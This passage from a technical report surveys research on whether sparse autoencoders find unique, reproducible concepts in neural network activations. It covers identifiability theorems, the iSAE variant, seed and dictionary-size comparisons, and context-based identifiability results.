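η = 2√k·ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The bound is tighter if the error is small, few atoms are active, the weights vary a lot and the atoms that occur together are easy to tell apart. A similar bound holds for the codes. With everything else fixed, both bounds shrink to zero in proportion to ε.

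The proof is an approximate version of the covering argument for sparse codes. Among the inputs with a given active set in the first SAE, k sufficiently varied ones must share an active set in the second SAE. The two corresponding subspaces must then be close, and η bounds the sine of the largest angle between them. The approximate isometry property prevents different subspaces of the same SAE from being almost parallel, so their intersections still approximately isolate each atom.

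The original proof had a gap in its first step. It assumed that each active set has k varied inputs, but those inputs might have different active sets in the second SAE. Squires and Ravikumar's one-line argument for exact sparse codes does not rule out a similar possibility. Nelson and colleagues found the gap in the original proof after the paper was accepted, while translating the proof into Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. They fixed it with a stronger assumption about how the weights vary. Lean has verified the explicit bounds, but the step from the new assumption to the k varied inputs is a conventional proof.

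The theorem requires errors far smaller than those of real SAEs. The limit on ε is

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

In the paper's experiments, every activation vector has length 1 and k is 40. Even in the most favourable case, with δ = 0 and ζ about 1, the limit is about 0.0066. The typical error of the language model SAEs was about 0.4, about 60 times the limit, so the theorem does not apply to them.

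The circle is also outside its scope. With seven atoms, the largest error is 0.43, but the limit is below 0.002. Adding atoms makes the error larger relative to the limit. The largest error falls in proportion to 1/m, but the limit falls at least as fast as 1/m³, because the atoms become harder to tell apart.

The conditions are sufficient for runs to agree, but not necessary. In the artificial data mentioned earlier, a five-step encoder brought almost complete agreement even though the typical error was about 0.03, which is also above the limit.

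### The identifiable SAE in practice

Nelson and colleagues change a TopK SAE in up to three ways. First, they keep the k largest entries by absolute value and preserve their signs, which removes the need for pairs of opposite atoms. Second, they penalise a high isometry score, calculated for the 80 atoms with the largest entries before the encoder sets any to zero. These two changes give the identifiable SAE, or iSAE. A version called iSAE-ME adds the third change, replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step encoder that feeds each code into the next step.

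They tested these changes on layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. Activations in both have 768 coordinates, and each SAE had 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active. The table compares training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Overlap is the number of active atoms two runs share on an input, divided by the number active in either run.

| | Squared error | Mean cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of active sets |
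|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with signs | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| **DINOv2** | | | |
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| TopK with signs | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On both networks, iSAE was more consistent than TopK but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. iSAE-ME had the lowest error and the least overlap. No version achieved both the lower error and the better stability promised in the abstract.

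The results also only partly support the idea behind the penalty. On Pythia, signed weights accounted for all the gain in overlap, and adding the penalty reduced the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. The penalty did make the dictionary itself easier to use consistently. With codes from a separate algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, the penalty raised the overlap between runs from 0.398 to 0.472. On DINOv2, the penalty increased the overlap under both methods of finding codes.

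The artificial data favour signed weights by design, because the true codes contain negative values that an ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent with a single atom. Signed weights reduced the squared error on the artificial data from 0.447 to 0.318, but increased it on both real networks.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle for iSAE-ME, since its encoder is flexible enough to achieve a low error. They also mention that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations. As with the circle, several dictionaries may also approximate the activations about equally well. Comparing runs with different seeds cannot distinguish between these explanations.

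Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, independently tested iSAE on the vision model CLIP, with 12,288 atoms, about 128 of them active. The mean cosine between matched atoms was 0.683 for iSAE and 0.558 for TopK. Their own method, which optimises the code separately for each input and discourages similar atoms from being active together, reached 0.780 on CLIP and came much closer to perfect agreement on artificial data. They suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, or may not be sparse sums of fixed directions.

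Greater consistency did not always make single atoms more useful. When Choi and colleagues used the best single atom to recognise image classes, iSAE scored 0.24 on CLIP and TopK scored 0.46, though the gap almost disappeared with five atoms. In tests by Nelson and colleagues, setting atoms to zero also removed misleading correlations better with TopK. They point out that zero clearly means "absent" when weights cannot be negative, but may be the midpoint between two opposites when weights are signed.

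### Wrong codes from a correct dictionary

Codes can be wrong even when the dictionary and the reconstructions are perfect. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, derives upper and lower bounds on these errors. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and the codes' sparsity, which fits the earlier result that low coherence makes sufficiently sparse codes unique.

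The lower bound comes from instability in how the encoder and decoder act together on codes. The paper adds a self-consistency penalty to reduce this instability, which improved the codes on artificial and real data.

But consistency alone does not guarantee correct codes. In the first example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues, the SAE's wrong code decodes to exactly the original features, so encoding those features again returns the same wrong code.

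When z does contain enough information, a better encoder can help. On one artificial dataset, Choi and colleagues trained a TopK SAE whose atoms had a mean cosine of 0.982 with the true directions. The correlation between its codes and the true codes was 0.862, and optimising the code for each input, with the dictionary fixed, raised it to 0.947. With four times as many concepts, the SAE learned a poor dictionary, with a mean cosine of 0.181. Optimising the codes then improved the reconstructions slightly but left the correlation at 0.023.

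## Experiments on trained networks: do different runs find the same concepts?

Researchers can train several SAEs on the same network and compare them. The SAEs may disagree because several explanations fit or because training did not find the best one. They may agree only because they share a bias, such as the sparsity penalty's tendency to merge "dog" and "poodle". Changing only the random seed does not remove such a bias. Changing the number of atoms or the SAEs' training data is a stricter test, because the network's concepts should not depend on either.

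### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on the sixth feedforward block of the language model Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Atoms have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder's weights. An atom counted as shared if both runs of the algorithm gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the atoms were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

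They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's atoms had no partner in any of the other eight. If every atom had an independent 58 per cent chance of lacking a partner in each comparison, only about 1 per cent would lack one in all eight. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in particular atoms, while others recur across SAEs.

Atoms without a partner were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the atom was active, compared with an average of 0.72. But the atom matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A convincing label is therefore not evidence that a second run would find the same atom.

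Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Longer training did raise the overlap, which suggests that optimisation is part of the problem. But the loss has many optima even when the dictionary is unique, since reordering the atoms always gives another optimum. To tell whether runs stopped at poor optima or found different dictionaries that achieve the same lowest loss, we would need to know how close each run came to the lowest possible loss, and nobody knows that minimum for a real network.

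Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on layer 8 of the same model, using 500 million tokens, and measured agreement by the average absolute cosine of the paired atoms. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. This figure shows what is achievable rather than what a typical run gives, because they had searched for the training settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE.

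Song and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.80, which is not the share of atoms that agree. They also report how many pairs fall into each range of cosines, and 83 per cent lie above 0.58. Given these counts and the average, between roughly half and 83 per cent of the pairs exceed 0.7. The lower end is not far from the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found under a stricter rule. A high average can also hide differences in how two SAEs use their atoms, as it did for the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues.

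The two studies contradict each other on which type of SAE is more consistent. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and gated SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, than with TopK, even at equal sparsity. On Pythia, Song and colleagues found that TopK and a closely related type were the most consistent of seven. Their ReLU SAEs had many atoms that were hardly ever active, which lowered the average. Paulo and Belrose also mention earlier reports of over 90 per cent overlap on GPT-2, for smaller ReLU SAEs. One of the papers they cite, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), describes its training as robust across two seeds. Since the networks, sizes and ways of choosing settings all differ, the results do not establish that either type is more consistent in general.

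Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer TopK. If the encoder recovers every code f with at most k active atoms from its decoding Df, so that E(Df) = f, then no two such codes have the same decoding, and the dictionary satisfies the spark condition. However, perfect reconstruction guarantees E(Df) = f only for the codes that the encoder produces. The other codes never arise in training, so the loss does not force the encoder to recover them.

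### Which atoms come back

Atoms that are active more often are more likely to reappear in another run. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, atoms active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.514 with their partners, compared with 0.964 for the most frequently active atoms. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency, but some of their unmatched atoms were active more often than atoms that all nine SAEs shared.

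Rarity alone does not make a concept unidentifiable in the population setting, because P gives the exact probability of even the rarest combination. It matters a great deal in a finite sample, where an atom active on 2.4 tokens per million has only about 1,200 active examples in 500 million tokens. Replacing such an atom with something else would also raise the loss only slightly. The link with frequency is therefore at least as much evidence of limited data and limited dictionary space as of rival explanations.

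*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated for each atom the probability that a similar one reappears in another run. Across several networks, layers and SAE types, most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the network's predictions came from the stable atoms. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. This explains how SAEs can perform alike with different atoms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its atoms are reproducible.

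But unstable atoms can still reflect real concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with concepts that each occupy several dimensions. Different runs found the same subspace for such a concept but divided it into different atoms, much as seven atoms can cover a circle from any starting angle. The number of matched atoms would be low here, even though the runs agree on the subspace.

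### Changing the number of atoms

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a canonical list of concepts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 atoms on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and two with 16,384 and 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, inserts atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now added twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used each atom's cosine similarity to the nearest atom in the smaller SAE to predict its effect. When they moved atoms from the 1,536-atom SAE to the 768-atom one, those with a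 cosine below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and more similar ones tended to worsen it. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4.

Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but it is not evidence against a unique list of concepts. If a network had one long list, a small SAE would have to leave some concepts out, and a larger one would add them.

The more serious challenge is that an atom in a large SAE can resemble several atoms in a smaller one. Such an atom may be a compound of the kind that a sparsity penalty favours, for example one atom for "blue square" instead of separate atoms for "blue" and "square". To look for these compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. It split an atom for Einstein into parts they labelled "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts resembled atoms in smaller SAEs.

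This is good evidence that a large SAE's atoms can sometimes be split into parts. It is less clear whether the parts are the true concepts. As with cat+car and cat−car, being able to decompose one list into another does not determine which list is basic. The meta-SAE selects the sparse one, and its agreement with smaller SAEs may partly reflect a bias toward sparsity that all these SAEs share. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying several dictionary sizes for a given task.

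### A theory in which larger dictionaries converge

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique list of concepts could exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. Their "atomic features" are what this report calls concepts, not the atoms of an SAE. They postulate that every activation vector is exactly z = Gc, where c is non-negative and has at most s active concepts. They also require the dictionary G to satisfy ‖Gv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, for some γ > 0 and every v with up to 2s nonzero entries, which ensures that different sparse codes produce different activation vectors.

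The first theorem extends the uniqueness results for sparse codes to dictionaries that differ in size from G. It assumes that every set of s concepts occurs, in sufficiently varied amounts. Every exact dictionary then needs at least s active atoms on some inputs, and at least 2s if it has fewer atoms than there are concepts. An exact dictionary with the same size and the same s as G must be G itself, up to the order of its atoms. The theorem does not cover dictionaries with more atoms than there are concepts, which could add atoms for compounds such as "blue square".

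The second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too small. Let pᵢ be the probability that concept i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all concepts after the m most common. Take any dictionary of m atoms whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for that size, with at most s atoms active and the same limit γ. It must then contain a close match for every concept with

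pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C does not depend on m or on the total number of concepts. One condition is that no concept almost always accompanies another. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers a longer and longer initial stretch of the list of concepts, ordered from common to rare. If the probabilities fall in proportion to 1/i², for example, the length of this stretch grows like √m, and it takes four times as many atoms to double it.

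The proof is another approximate version of the covering argument, but its constant exceeds 10⁷⁷ when s = 32. The guarantee then applies only if T(m) is below 10⁻⁷⁷, because no pᵢ can exceed 1. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs recovered far more in simulations. For dictionaries of realistic size, experiments therefore test the general idea rather than the theorem.

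A third theorem allows for parents and children. It guarantees atoms that are active on the right inputs, but not atoms with the right directions, because Dorrell's way of rewriting a parent and its child also works in reverse. One can add a multiple of the amount of "poodle" to the amount of "dog" and subtract the same multiple of the dog direction from the poodle direction. Both atoms stay active on exactly the same pictures, but deleting "poodle" then has a different effect. The theorem rules out the original rewriting, which leads to absorption, by assuming that the amount of "poodle" is sometimes much larger than the amount of "dog", in which case the rewriting would make the amount of "dog" negative.

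### Testing the three predictions

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions: many atoms of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different data should share atoms for concepts common in both datasets, and sufficiently large SAEs should recover both parents and children. They tested these on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors, repeatedly doubling the number of atoms from 512 to 131,072 while raising k from 32 to 128.

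For the first prediction, an atom counted as persistent if it had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6 per cent of atoms were persistent on Gemini and 69.4 per cent on Nemotron. Comparing atoms by the inputs on which they were active, instead of by their directions, gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. More common atoms were again more likely to persist.

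A control with new random seeds makes these figures easier to interpret:

| Atoms in the Gemini SAE | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 512 atoms, the two runs agree almost completely, but at least 32.6 per cent of the atoms match between runs without persisting across the larger SAEs. Either these atoms are mixtures that a small dictionary reliably produces, or some larger SAE is missing a true concept. In both cases, agreement between seeds alone would overstate how reliably SAEs find true concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest the first explanation. One of their 4,096-atom SAEs has an atom that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE has separate atoms for these.

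To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the atoms matched across any two collections, compared with at most 15 per cent, and usually 0, of the directions from principal component analysis. So not every method finds this agreement, but principal component analysis is not a very demanding comparison. Texts that form dense clusters could produce repeatable directions even if no sparse dictionary had generated the vectors. Some of the examples for the largest SAE's atoms are near-identical food labels about a 2,000-calorie diet. Cluster centres from a method such as k-means would be a more informative comparison, but Peng and colleagues used k-means to compare how common the units were, not to compare matches across collections.

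The third prediction concerns feature splitting. Peng and colleagues looked for atoms that recognise the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of organisms. On average, the best atom for each category was most accurate in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. This is partly because larger SAEs offer more atoms to choose from, but that does not explain why some concepts disappeared and came back as the SAEs grew. On Gemini, the atom for words starting with "a" was active on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab" in the smallest SAE, 24 per cent in the 2,048-atom SAE and 95 per cent in the largest.

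The theory predicts such a return, but the main cause here was the smaller SAEs' lower k (the number of atoms allowed to be active at once), not their number of atoms. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest, 128. Merging "starts with a" and "starts with ab" into one atom is efficient when too few atoms can be active at once, just as a limit of one active atom favours the merged poodle atom.

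### How much of the conflict remains

Once the sizes and matching rules are taken into account, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Here are their main results for runs that differ in the random seed:

| Study | Network | Atoms | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner, cosine of atoms and encoder weights at least 0.7 | 42% |
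| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of atoms | 0.80 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | Cosine of atoms at least 0.7 | 54.5% |

At 32,768 atoms, Peng and colleagues found only somewhat more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did, even though Peng and colleagues used a more lenient rule. Their higher figures come from smaller SAEs, where Paulo and Belrose also saw more overlap. All the studies that looked at frequency found that common atoms are more reproducible. It is still uncertain how much the network matters. Peng and colleagues used vectors from embedding models, which summarise whole texts, whereas the other studies used activations at single tokens inside language models. Peng and colleagues name such activations as the next thing to test.

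Their theory allows for many unmatched atoms, because it guarantees recovery of only the most common concepts. This makes it consistent with the earlier findings but also hard to refute. Since C is unknown in practice, the theory does not specify how many atoms should match, and a match rate of 30 per cent would fit it as well as 70 per cent.

Peng and colleagues differ more substantially from Leask and colleagues, who expect larger SAEs to contain more compounds. Peng and colleagues expect fewer, provided that k grows too. Both could be right about different cases. The recovery principle covers SAEs with fewer atoms than the network has concepts, while training favors compounds when there are atoms to spare or the sparsity limit is too tight. Nobody knows how many concepts a real network has, so it is hard to say which case applies.

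### A stability score for a single dictionary

Hu and colleagues report 99.8 per cent "stability" for their own SAEs, but this figure concerns whether codes are unique within one dictionary, not whether different runs agree. Two dictionaries can both get a perfect score without sharing an atom. For example, the perpendicular directions g₁ and g₂ have zero coherence, and so do g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂.

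Hu and colleagues also report that their SAEs explain 99.9 per cent of the variance of the activations, against 48.8 per cent for existing SAEs. The existing SAEs were trained on ordinary text, while theirs were trained on the same kind of data as the test, activations at the ends of about 20,000 entity names. For Gemma 2 2B, each of their SAEs had more than 36,000 atoms. An SAE with more atoms than training vectors could reconstruct every vector exactly by giving each its own atom. Theirs did not simply do this, since they used several atoms per name, but with so many atoms available, a near-perfect fit is weak evidence for a particular list. The method still mattered, since ReLU SAEs on the same model explained 91 to 97 per cent of the variance, with stability scores between 42 and 83 per cent.

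### Tests with known concepts

Researchers can check results directly on artificial data because they know the true dictionary. Song and colleagues generated vectors in eight dimensions from 16 random directions, with three active at a time. The atoms of a TopK SAE with the correct size and k had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. A ReLU SAE reached 0.63, which is close to chance, since 16 random directions would reach about 0.6 when paired as well as possible with the true ones.

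They then gave the SAE the wrong number of atoms, with eight concepts active at a time:

| Atoms | True concepts | Average cosine with the truth | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first case, each SAE contains good versions of nearly all the concepts, yet the runs seem to disagree. This is because the comparison between runs includes the 80 spare atoms, which can end up anywhere, while the comparison with the true concepts uses only the best 80. Part of the disagreement between SAEs on real networks could have this harmless cause. In the second case, there are fewer atoms than concepts, and both scores fall.

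Song and colleagues conclude that agreement between runs is a practical lower bound on agreement with the truth. This held in their simulations, but it does not hold in general. Principal component analysis, for example, returned the same mixtures of cat and car every time, so its runs agreed without separating the two concepts.

In one simulation, some concepts were more common than others. Ten groups of 80 concepts shared an SAE with 80 atoms, and each group's probability was inversely proportional to its rank. The number of atoms a group received was roughly proportional to its probability raised to the power 1.4. By this rule, the most common group gets about 38 atoms and the rarest gets one or two. Common concepts therefore get more than their proportional share of atoms, which fits the pattern in real networks.

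Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied real networks using text with known concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. By repeating some sentences, they could set how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. For each concept, they looked for the atom whose activity correlated most strongly with the label.

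Linear classifiers trained on the labels did much better than SAEs until the correlation reached about 0.9. The best SAEs were usually TopK and one trained on the differences between pairs of sentences. The correlation also affected how well the atoms matched the labels. SpaDE, the SAE designed for curved boundaries, kept its score up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse, while the SAE trained on sentence pairs was unaffected even by a perfect correlation.

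Most atoms responded to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many atoms, and about ten atoms were needed to predict a concept as well as possible. Mueller and colleagues interpret this as feature splitting. They also found that steering a single atom often changed several concepts, although the atom had seemed to represent only one.

The labels describe the sentences, however, and may not match the network's own concepts. A network could represent laboratories, planets and experiments separately, without a single concept of science. Ten atoms for "science" would then be a correct result rather than a failure to find one concept. The success of the linear classifiers does not show whether the network has one concept of science or several, because a classifier can read a single concept or add up ten.

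## Adding labels, contexts and interventions

Mueller and colleagues used their sentence labels only to score the SAEs, but labels can also be evidence about the concepts. Suppose we know something about each input besides its activation vector, such as the website a text came from or the animal a photograph shows. Each value of this extra variable is a context. We then have one feature distribution per context instead of a single distribution P, and a correct explanation has to fit all of them with the same mixing.

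### Two contexts and one rotation

Let c₁ and c₂ be independent Gaussian concepts with mean 0, and let z = Rc, where R is an unknown rotation. In the first context, both concepts have variance 1. The covariance matrix of z is then RRᵀ = I for every R, so this context reveals nothing about the rotation. In the second context, c₁ has variance 4 and c₂ still has variance 1. The covariance matrix is now

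Σ₂ = R · diag(4, 1) · Rᵀ,

and its eigenvectors are the columns of R, up to order and sign. For example, if R turns the plane by 30 degrees, Σ₂ has the rows (3.25, 1.30) and (1.30, 1.75). Its eigenvectors are (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87), which are the two concept directions. The rival concepts c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ are independent in the first context, but in the second their covariance is 4 − 1 = 3.

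The same method works for any invertible mixing matrix G. If D₁ and D₂ are the diagonal matrices of concept variances in the two contexts, then

Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = G · D₂D₁⁻¹ · G⁻¹,

so the concept directions are the eigenvectors of a matrix that we can compute. They are unique up to order and scale if every concept's variance changes by a different factor. Variances of (4, 4) in the second context would not have helped.

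With labels, this calculation uses only covariances, so the concepts have to be uncorrelated within each context but don't have to be Gaussian. If they are Gaussian, we could do without the labels, because the pooled features form a finite Gaussian mixture, from which we can recover both covariance matrices.

We need to assume that the mixing stays the same, meaning that the network computes z the same way in both contexts. The noise may differ, for instance if the second context consists of photographs taken at night.

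### Nonlinear mixing

Contexts can also help when the mixing is nonlinear and independence alone leaves infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved the first rigorous uniqueness result of this kind in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016). They divide a time series into segments and train a network to recognise which segment each data point came from. If the concepts' distributions vary suitably between segments, applying linear ICA to the features the network learns recovers each concept up to a function of that concept alone.

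Khemakhem and colleagues allow any observed variable u to define the contexts. They assume that the concepts are independent within each context. Cat and car may still be correlated overall, for instance because both are common in street photographs and rare in landscapes. They also assume that each concept has a density of the form

p(cᵢ | u) = qᵢ(cᵢ) · exp(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u) Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ)) / Zᵢ(u),

where the k functions Tᵢⱼ are the same in every context and only their weights λᵢⱼ change. For a normal concept whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the functions are cᵢ and cᵢ².

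To see why contexts help, ignore the noise and compare the density of z in two contexts. A nonlinear mixing stretches some regions of concept space and compresses others, which multiplies the density of z by an unknown factor. But the factor is the same in every context, so it cancels:

log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ (λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)) Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ) + constant.

We know the left-hand side. With d concepts, the right-hand side contains dk unknown quantities Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ), and each context beyond the first adds one linear equation. So dk + 1 contexts are enough if the equations are independent. For two normally distributed concepts with changing means and variances, that is five contexts. Any two models that fit all the contexts then agree on these quantities up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

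This linear map could still mix the concepts. Under further smoothness conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues rule out mixing if k is at least 2, or if k is 1 and the functions are not monotonic, as when only the variances change. The concepts are then identifiable up to their order and a separate function applied to each.

They also show that the mixing remains if the concepts are normal with fixed, equal variances and only their means change. We can then rotate the concepts and their means together without changing the distribution in any context. Contexts that only shift the average amounts of cat and car therefore cannot separate the two concepts, unless we also know which concept each context shifts.

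The theorem requires an injective mixing function and no more concepts than coordinates, so it does not cover superposition. In a simulation with five concepts and 40 contexts, the recovered concepts had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored the contexts failed. Khemakhem and colleagues also built a dataset in which a single coordinate was almost enough to identify the context. On this dataset, Hyvärinen and Morioka's method could classify the contexts accurately without learning the densities precisely, so it did not separate the concepts. After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in their proof for discrete features and withdrew that part of the result. The result still applies to continuous features, such as activation vectors.

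### Recovering only the concepts of interest

If a network has thousands of concepts, a theorem that recovers all of them needs thousands of contexts. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts someone cares about. They let the hidden vector c have any number of dimensions and almost any distribution. A simple concept, such as redness, is a vector a, and its value for an input is the inner product a·c. All inputs with the value b therefore lie on an affine subspace, a flat surface a·c = b that need not pass through the origin.

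The contexts are one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones, such as pictures of dark red objects. The filtering is imprecise. An input enters a filtered dataset with probability proportional to exp(−(b − a·c)²/(2σ²)), where b is the target value of a·c.

Two datasets filtered on the same concept, with targets b and b′, show why this works. The difference between their log densities is

(b − b′)(a·c)/σ² + constant.

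This gives us the concept's value up to scale and shift, however nonlinear the mixing is and whatever else c contains. The general theorem needs fewer datasets, and n + 2 are typically enough for n concepts, so five concepts take seven datasets even if c has 1,000 dimensions. The concepts must be linearly independent, the filters and their targets must vary enough, and for every two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. The researcher doesn't have to know which dataset filters on which concept.

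Being able to read a concept's value is not enough to know how to edit the concept. Suppose labels show that c₁ is always equal to the first coordinate of z, and that z = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂. Then g₂ must point along the second axis, but g₁ could be (1, t) for any number t. Removing the first concept from z = (3, 1) gives (0, 1 − 3t), which depends on the unknown t. We could determine t if we also had labels for c₂, or if we knew that c₁ and c₂ were uncorrelated.

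In simulations with two to four concepts and nonlinear mixing, Rajendran and colleagues recovered the concepts' values with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. They also steered the language model LLaMA 7B towards truthful answers, using a weighted average of the differences between its activations on true and false answers. Accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for an unweighted average, but the weighted average disturbed the model's other predictions more than the unweighted one did. The steering experiment does not test the theorem, because they assumed that the model represents truthfulness linearly.

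### Comparing classes

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) does not assume a particular shape for the concept distributions. Its contexts are classes, and a class is linked to a concept if the class affects that concept's distribution. In the paper's example, sharks are linked to "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles to "ocean" and "shell". Comparing two classes separates the concepts linked to only one of them from all the concepts linked to the other. So "shell" no longer mixes with the shark's concepts, but "predator" and "sleek body" may still mix with each other.

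Recovering every concept individually requires more varied classes. Each concept must be linked to at least one class, and the classes not linked to it must together be linked to all the other concepts. The concepts that depend on the class are then identifiable up to order and an invertible function of each. The condition fails if all classes share the same concepts. For instance, if "barks" and "furry" are linked to every breed of dog, comparing breeds cannot separate them.

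The theorem also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class. It covers only rival explanations with no more links between classes and concepts than the true one has, which is a sparsity assumption. The theorem therefore identifies the simplest explanation, but a rival with more links might fit every class equally well.

In simulations, Zheng and colleagues recovered the concepts more accurately when the data met their conditions. They also applied the method to five image datasets, changing one recovered concept at a time and inspecting the resulting pictures. For pullovers, the concepts seemed to be sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained mixed, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the classes sharing those concepts.

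### Predicting contexts nobody has observed

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend the intersection test to contexts, which they call attributes. A transition between two models must now convert the concept distributions correctly in every observed context at once, so fewer transitions pass. Yi and colleagues express this through the attribute potential,

Δ(c) = log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

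which describes how the concept distribution in context a differs from that in a reference context a₀. Every allowed transition must preserve these potentials.

In the main example, p(c | a) is proportional to q(c)·exp(f(a)·c), where the vector f(a) describes the effect of context a. The potentials are then linear in c. If the differences f(a) − f(a₀) span the whole concept space, the concepts are identifiable up to an affine map. If they span only part of it, the theorem guarantees this only for the component of c in that part.

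The framework also covers interventions, which change how certain concepts arise and leave the rest alone, such as adding cats to photographs. The potential then involves only the changed concepts and their direct causes. A perfect intervention cuts a concept off from its causes. Yi and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, when the mixing and the causal relations are both linear, one perfect intervention per concept is sufficient to determine the concepts and, in the worst case, necessary.

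They also ask when two models that agree on the observed contexts must agree on a new one. Suppose we have observed the features with no additions, with cats added and with cars added. If the two effects add up in f, then

f(both) = f(cats) + f(cars) − f(none),

and any two models that agree on the first three contexts must agree on the fourth. The effects may also interact in pairs. With ten possible additions, the 56 contexts that contain at most two of them determine the features in all 1,024 combinations. Without some such structure, f could take any value in a new context, and nothing would follow.

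The predictions can be unique even when the concepts are not. In the example with cats and cars, the differences in f span at most two dimensions. If c has three dimensions, part of c remains undetermined, but all equivalent models still predict the same features for the fourth context. Correctly predicting the features for a new context is therefore not evidence that a model has the right concepts.

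The paper contains no experiments. Its theorems require every context to allow the same concept values, which excludes interventions that set a concept to exactly zero.

### What a prediction task fixes

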